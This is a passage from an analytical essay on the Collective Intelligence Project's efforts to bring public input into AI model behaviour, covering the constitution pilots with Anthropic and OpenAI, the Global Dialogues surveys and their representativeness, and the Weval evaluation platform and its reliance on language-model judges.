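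The Anthropic pilot was close to Level 2 in that it produced a constitution Anthropic could train on directly, but Anthropic had not promised to use it. The company could have agreed to put the public's principles into the next Claude unless it rejected them on grounds published beforehand. It would have kept its veto but would have had to explain why it left out so many of the principles.

CIP largely concedes the objection. It wrote in its report on the OpenAI pilot that public input must be tied to actual decision-making, and in its roadmap it treats the power to compel as something still to be built. The remaining disagreement is over whether advisory pilots lead to binding ones or replace them. Ovadya and colleagues are hopeful, arguing that early efforts build the skills needed for stronger ones and that sharing power may harm a company less than new regulation or a loss of public trust.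 The Odyssean Institute fears that participation will become a symbolic gesture. So far, the two pilots support the Institute's view more, since neither company committed to a stronger process afterwards.

Making a process binding too early is also risky because, as Ovadya and colleagues warn, an organisation could bind itself to a badly made decision. At Level 3, for example, Anthropic would have had to keep the public's "least scary" principle, despite its apparent side effect on storytelling. Level 2 is a more sensible next step because it would have let Anthropic reject the principle openly.

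### What the companies did next

OpenAI later collected public input itself on the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person read five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each and explained the ranking. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time.

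That figure is less impressive than it looks. If OpenAI compared the responses two at a time, a random ranking would have agreed with people about half the time. OpenAI also acknowledged that the reasoning model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected its rankings, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models turned them into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to *Positive Alignment* (2026), the rejected proposals included allowing custom political content and erotica. OpenAI explained that participants had judged single responses without considering wider effects, such as mass political persuasion.

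This concern is reasonable, because somebody may like a political message written for them without thinking about what happens when everybody gets one. But OpenAI could have raised it with the participants and asked them again, as the organisers of a citizens' assembly would. It did not check its final proposals with them.

The process improved on OpenAI's reply to CIP because the company published the data and discussed what it had rejected. It was still Level 1, because OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and made the decisions. OpenAI also said it was less likely to change the rules that rank highest in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists public feedback as one of several sources of changes. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change. Staff from across the company approve the final text, and no outside council has a vote.

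Anthropic moved further from the 2023 pilot. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) replaced the short list of principles with a long document that explains the company's reasoning. They credit several Claude models as co-authors and thank colleagues and external reviewers. Willison (2026) counted fifteen named outsiders, two of them Catholic clergy, and ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* mentions experts in law, psychology and philosophy. Expert review is not public consultation, though it may well improve a draft.

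The legal scholar Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, complained that Anthropic's new 79-page constitution does not mention the 2023 experiment or use any of its lessons. He also rejected the defence that somebody has to decide and Anthropic is at least deciding thoughtfully. He said this confuses transparency with legitimacy, since publishing rules does not make a company accountable to the people who live with them. He went too far in saying that the company's product side had ignored the evidence, because Claude 3 included a principle from the experiment. But he was right that Anthropic makes the decisions in the new constitution.

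The new format also makes CIP's method harder to use. It is easier to vote on a short statement such as "AI should be respectful" than on many pages of connected argument, and Askell and colleagues say they generally prefer cultivating good judgment to giving the model strict rules. A public process would now have to work more like a committee revising a draft. Even then it would not cover every model, because the constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models and some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. Abiri points out that these include models for the US military, where the public might most want a say.

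CIP's approach has therefore spread only partly. Large AI companies now accept that they can ask the public how models should behave, and Ovadya and colleagues also list experiments at Meta and Google DeepMind. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to CIP, since OpenAI was funding its own experiments in the same year as CIP's pilots. The companies still make the final decisions, and OpenAI's 2025 process gave an outside organisation less control over the question than CIP had in 2023.

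Some researchers would rather start with a model that a public body controls. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a cycle in which members of the public help to draft, test and revise the constitution of a state-backed model, and argues that a public mandate gives the model a legitimacy that commercial AI cannot have. A government could promise in advance to adopt the result, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has done. But the constitution would govern only that model, so people who used ChatGPT or Claude would have no more say over those systems than before.

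## From single assemblies to recurring surveys and evaluations, late 2024 to 2026

CIP designed each of its first assemblies around one decision by a partner organisation. From late 2024, it put more effort into work it could repeat without waiting for a partner. In Global Dialogues, a recurring online process, CIP asks people in about 70 countries what they want from AI. Weval is a platform for turning public and expert judgments into evaluations of AI models.

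### Why the emphasis moved

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) moved from single assemblies to recurring surveys partly because of cost. In *2024*, its review of that year, CIP put the cost of an in-person deliberative poll at $1–2 million and that of a global assembly at more than $10 million. It said its first pilot of Global Dialogues was 10 to 100 times cheaper, which implies a cost of very roughly $100,000, or about $80 for each of the 1,200 participants. At that price, CIP could ask the same questions several times a year and see how the answers changed.

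The other reason was that evaluations can influence decisions about AI. In *When Safety Evals Select Against the Best Responses*, published in April 2026, the Collective Intelligence Project argued that evaluations "shape what gets funded, what gets fixed, and what gets shipped". Dai (2026) similarly argues in *Who is the public?* that the public has important things to say about AI that decision-makers rarely hear, and that evaluations built from public feedback might convey those views to them.

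This works only if developers care about the test. They have good reason to care about scores that customers and rivals watch, but a test nobody watches would influence them no more than a report. Evaluations also leave out much of what people want, as the OpenAI pilot showed.

Between the assemblies and the evaluations, CIP used lessons from the Anthropic pilot to build Community Models, a platform on which a group can write its own constitution and use it to steer a model without an AI company's permission. One early version followed Brazil's *Marco Civil da Internet*, a law on internet rights, and CIP was also working on a chatbot for people leaving prison. In its review of 2024, CIP listed Community Models first among its plans for 2025. It left them out of its review of 2025, although it had published a post about them that November.

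### How a Global Dialogue works

Prolific, a company that finds participants for online studies, recruits about 1,000 people for each round. According to *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), a case study for Prolific, the company divides the world into regions and gives each one a share of the places equal to its share of the world's population, so Southeast Asia gets 8.5%. Prolific also balances the sample by sex and country in regions where it has plenty of participants. In regions where it has few, anyone can join until the places are filled.

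The discussion takes place on Remesh, an online platform. Participants answer an open question in their own words and then rate some of the other answers. Nobody can read a thousand answers in one sitting, so Remesh predicts how each person would have rated the ones they didn't see. It then uses both the actual and predicted ratings to rank the answers by estimated agreement. Participants write in one of seven languages (eight in the pilot), and the platform translates their answers for the others.

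Sessions last 15 to 60 minutes according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*, or 30 minutes according to Banks. Some questions recur in every round so that CIP can track changes. Others describe a scenario and ask what an AI model or a policymaker should do. Partner organisations can also add their own questions.

CIP still invites companies and governments to become committed audiences, but this is now the most demanding of five ways to take part. A Global Dialogue can go ahead even if no one has promised to respond to it.

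### What people answered

In the 2024 pilot, which covered 68 countries, more than 75% of participants preferred international coordination on AI to each country acting alone. A similar share said they would give up significant benefits, including advances in health, to stop any single actor from dominating AI. Because this sacrifice was hypothetical, the second result probably overstates what people would accept in practice.

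The 2025 results are mostly about how people live with chatbots. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, 67% of participants used AI for emotional support at least monthly. About 55% trusted AI chatbots, but only 34% trusted the companies that make them. After using AI, 44.5% felt more certain of their beliefs and 4.8% felt less certain. People were more protective of children. Although 80.7% thought AI was a valuable educational tool for children, 87.4% feared that children would become emotionally dependent on it. In 2026, CIP asked about mental health, how to share the wealth that AI creates, and AI's role in democracy.

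Some of CIP's summaries overstate its survey results. For example, CIP reported that one in three people believe their AI might be conscious. The survey question asked whether an AI had ever seemed to understand their emotions *or* seemed conscious, and 36.3% said yes. That group may include people who felt understood by a chatbot but didn't think it was conscious.

CIP also reported one of its best-known results in two incompatible ways. *Democracy and AI*, its review of 2025, said 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. The index report a month later gave 37% for that question, and 58% as the share who trusted chatbots more than representatives. The 37% is almost certainly right, because Agnew, CIP's research director, gives the same number for the same question.

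Even the corrected description of the 58% may be imprecise. Banks reports that 58% trust their chatbots and 30% trust their representatives, which doesn't show how many people trust chatbots *more*. If everyone who trusted their representatives also trusted chatbots, only 28% would trust a chatbot but not a representative. The distinction matters because a majority that prefers rule by AI would be a much more significant finding than a majority that finds chatbots reliable.

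The number of participants is also uncertain. CIP reported over 10,000 people in six dialogues in its review, but more than 6,000 in seven rounds in the index report. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) lists the size of each round. The first seven rounds add up to 7,522 participants, or 6,242 without the first, which was probably the 2024 pilot, so the lower count is sound. The higher count may include other projects, such as an exercise on political bias with about 1,000 Americans, but adding that exercise would still not bring the total to 10,000.

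### Whom a thousand people can represent

Hadfield, who works at CIP, and Konya, of Remesh, tested how closely the samples match the world's population. They split the population into groups and compared each group's share of the sample, p, with its share of the world, q:

GRI = 1 − ½ ∑ |p − q|, added up over all groups

A score of 1 means a perfect match. A score of 0.6 means that 40% of the sample would have to move to other groups to produce one. When a group is too small, analysts can give its members' answers more weight, but the estimate then depends heavily on a few people. The Collective Intelligence Project has published the average scores for Global Dialogues and the number of randomly chosen people who would give results as precise as those from the reweighted sample.

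| Groups compared | Average score | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.99 | 1,083 |
| Continent | 0.83 | 965 |
| Country and religion | 0.50 | 241 |
| Country and urban or rural home | 0.42 | 102 |
| Country, gender and age | 0.34 | 189 |

Global Dialogues samples match the world population well by gender and continent, but poorly by finer categories. A sample of 1,000 can score at most about 0.79 for matching country, gender and age together, because these combine into more than 2,600 groups. Global Dialogues scores less than half of that. A random sample of 102 people has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, compared with 3 points for 1,000 people.

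CIP points out that Global Dialogues scores better than the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey with about 58,000 participants per wave, which scores 0.20 on country, gender and age. It concludes that "deliberate design outperforms convenience sampling". This is unfair to the World Values Survey, which Hadfield and Konya themselves class among the large probability surveys. It interviews a large sample in each country to describe that country, so it scores badly on how well its combined sample matches the world's population. Global Dialogues has about 15 people per country on average, so an estimate for a typical country could easily be wrong by 25 percentage points.

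The score also doesn't measure whether the people in each group are typical of it, as Hadfield and Konya acknowledge. Everyone in a Global Dialogue has internet access and has signed up for online studies. A farmer's widow in rural Bihar and a female student in Patna who takes surveys for money are both Indian women, but they probably don't use chatbots equally often. The bias is probably worst in the findings that attract the most attention, which are about how many people use AI and how much they trust it. CIP's description of Global Dialogues as the "most representative signal" of what the world wants from AI is therefore too strong. Global Dialogues is better evidence about people who are already online and how their answers change between rounds.

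### Whether half an hour is deliberation

CIP says that Global Dialogues bring out considered judgments, which people reach after encountering trade-offs and disagreement. Participants see other people's answers, which most polls don't allow. But the pilot had forty questions, so someone who finished in an hour had an average of a minute and a half for each, including the time to read what others had written.

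In a recent assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends to advise their local government on using AI, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. They worked for more than 1,000 hours in total, or about 25 hours each, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. A Global Dialogue with 1,000 people takes about 500 hours in total, but only half an hour from each person. In that time people can report an experience or a first reaction, but they can't question an expert, go home and think, and come back with a different view, as assembly members can.

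Global Dialogues is closer to a good opinion poll with written reasons than to a citizens' assembly. A poll is the right tool for finding out what people do with AI, but it is a weaker basis for saying what the public would want after thinking hard about a difficult choice. Landemore (2026) argues in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* for a global citizens' assembly on that kind of choice, independent of both AI companies and national governments. CIP estimates that a global assembly would cost $10 million or more, which is a lot for a nonprofit but not for a group of governments deciding how fast AI should develop.

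### From public input to a model's score

To create an evaluation of political bias on Weval, CIP brought together about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives to discuss what makes an AI model biased. They settled on principles about truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, with over 70% agreement across the political groups. The process produced 400 prompts for the models and 107 criteria for judging the answers. In October 2026, CIP published lessons from a newer evaluation on free expression, with input from 2,200 people in the United States, Britain and India.

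An evaluation on Weval is a file that lists the prompts, the models to test and the criteria for their answers. Anyone can propose one, and the accepted files are public. The software sends the prompts to each model and collects the answers. A person or a program then has to judge whether each answer meets the criteria. If all 107 criteria applied to all 400 prompts, testing a single model would take 42,800 judgments. Even if most criteria apply to only a few prompts, having people repeat this work for every new model is slow and expensive, so test developers often use another language model as the judge.

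*LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, by CIP's founding engineer, Padolsey, shows why using language models as judges is risky. Padolsey tested about a dozen models. When choosing between two answers labelled A and B, they picked B about 61% of the time, and telling them to avoid favouring a position sometimes made the bias worse. Padolsey recommends scoring one answer at a time, which avoids this bias but has other problems. One model gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when clarity was the only criterion, but 4 when it scored other qualities as well. Judges rated the same text 1.68 for sexism on a scale from 1 to 5, but the equivalent of 3.17 on a scale from A to E. The models tested, such as GPT-4.1, are now old, so the exact numbers may have changed.

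Using several AI judges helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli's study from Apple, compared nine models with human annotators on whether one sentence follows from another. The models made so many of the same mistakes that together they gave only about as much information as two independent judges.

A language model judge that is equally lenient to every model can still rank them correctly, even if the scores mean little. The greater worry for public input is that the judge also interprets the criteria. Liberals and conservatives may agree that an answer on abortion should be neutral but disagree about whether a particular answer is. If a language model decides whether it is neutral, its developer's idea of neutrality replaces theirs. CIP could check for this by having people from each political group grade a sample of the answers and comparing their grades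 with the judge's.

Many of Weval's other evaluations draw on experts and local organisations instead of the general public. Before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, CIP and the civil society group Factum tested models on practical questions from voters. Most models gave generic answers, often even when the prompt included local details. The research group SimPPL tested advice on maternal health in three Indian languages, using questions that 20 medical professionals had reviewed. These tests are useful, and a public vote would be a poor way to settle medical facts, but the tests give the public little say over what counts as a good answer.

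### Human graders in India and tests of digital twins

Samiksha, a project CIP runs in India with Microsoft Research and Karya, relies on human graders. Karya is an organisation that pays people across India for small data tasks. CIP's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* explains that the team first interviewed civil society groups about what people in fields such as education and agriculture might ask a chatbot. Karya's workers then wrote many more questions and compared different models' answers to a sample of them. By the end of 2025 the project had more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and over 100,000 human judgments.

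This avoids the problems with AI judges and covers languages that most tests leave out. But it is expensive to repeat, and a worker who can tell whether an answer in Kannada is clear may not know whether its advice on a crop disease is correct. CIP says experts oversee the work, which matters more for judging accuracy than for judging clarity.

CIP has also used Global Dialogues to test digital twins, models that imitate how a particular person or group would respond. A company might consult such a model instead of asking real people. In CIP's test, a model predicts how a group, such as young women in one region, answered a question, and the prediction is compared with the group's actual answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) warns that matching the answers to each question separately can miss how a population's views fit together. For example, if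 half of a group fears losing work to AI and half wants strict regulation, a model could get both figures right and still be wrong about how many people hold both views.

Sample size also limits the comparison. With about 15 participants per country, CIP often has too few real answers to tell whether a twin of a small group is accurate. The comparison is more reliable for large groups, but the groups that models are likely to misrepresent are often small.

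### Measuring good answers

In its April 2026 essay, CIP argued that tests for harm can reward mediocre answers. In its example, a person tells a chatbot that they have been feeling hopeless. A model that offers sympathy and a crisis line number passes a typical safety test, but a good therapist would ask what the person feels hopeless about and since when. CIP called for "green lines", evaluations that measure how close an answer comes to expert practice, to complement the "red lines" that mark what a model must not do.

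That example is persuasive, but others in the essay are less so. A user with obsessive-compulsive disorder says they have washed their hands twenty times that day and asks which soap is best, and many models recommend one. CIP says this answer would pass a test of harm, but it also says the answer reinforces the compulsion, which is a harm that a better safety test would catch. CIP also claims that safety tests select against the best answers, but at least one of its results doesn't fit that claim well. When researchers instructed models to follow expert therapeutic practice, the models' safety scores rose from 54.5% to 68.8%.

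Measuring good answers makes public input more important, because people disagree more about what makes an answer good than about what makes one dangerous. CIP acknowledges this, and notes that a test based on individual self-fulfilment would favour different answers from one based on duties to family and community. It also concedes that there is no "connective layer" yet to turn people's varied input into criteria rigorous enough for a benchmark. Only four months earlier, in its review of 2025, CIP had said it had created a continuous loop from public input to evaluations to model behaviour. The political-bias project shows that public input can become criteria, but the later essay suggests that CIP did not yet have a dependable way to do this.

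### Who used the results

CIP says that Meta, the AI company Cohere, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs and the British and American AI safety institutes used findings from Global Dialogues to test their assumptions and shape their plans for evaluations. It also says that Weval's evaluations influenced how companies tuned their models and planned releases, and gave governments in India, Taiwan and Sri Lanka independent assessments. But in its review, CIP does not name a model, release or purchase that changed. OpenAI hosted a joint event with CIP, which shows interest in the work but not that OpenAI acted on it. The Claude 3 principle from the 2023 pilot remains better evidence of influence, because Anthropic confirmed it.

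CIP also has closer ties to the industry than it did in 2023, when it took no money from the developers in its pilots. Its partners in 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft Research and Mistral AI, and Anthropic was working with it on evaluations of legal and agricultural advice in India. Its funders included Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, as well as the Omidyar Network and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. CIP needs access to developers if it wants them to use its tests. But it now evaluates products made by its partners and by Google, so it has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. Publishing the evaluation files is a partial safeguard, since outsiders can rerun a test and check the scores.

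By 2027, CIP wants several governments and AI companies to use Global Dialogues and Weval as a permanent system, and to make the resulting evaluations part of their decisions about releasing, buying and overseeing models. It also wants tests of digital twins to become a standard part of evaluating AI agents that act for people. During 2026 it published its first annual index, completed the free-expression evaluation and continued the dialogues, with 1,103 people from 69 countries taking part in the round it reported in August. CIP can do all of that by itself, but to reach the 2027 goal it needs a company to hold back a model, or a government to refuse to buy one, because the model did badly on a test the public helped write.
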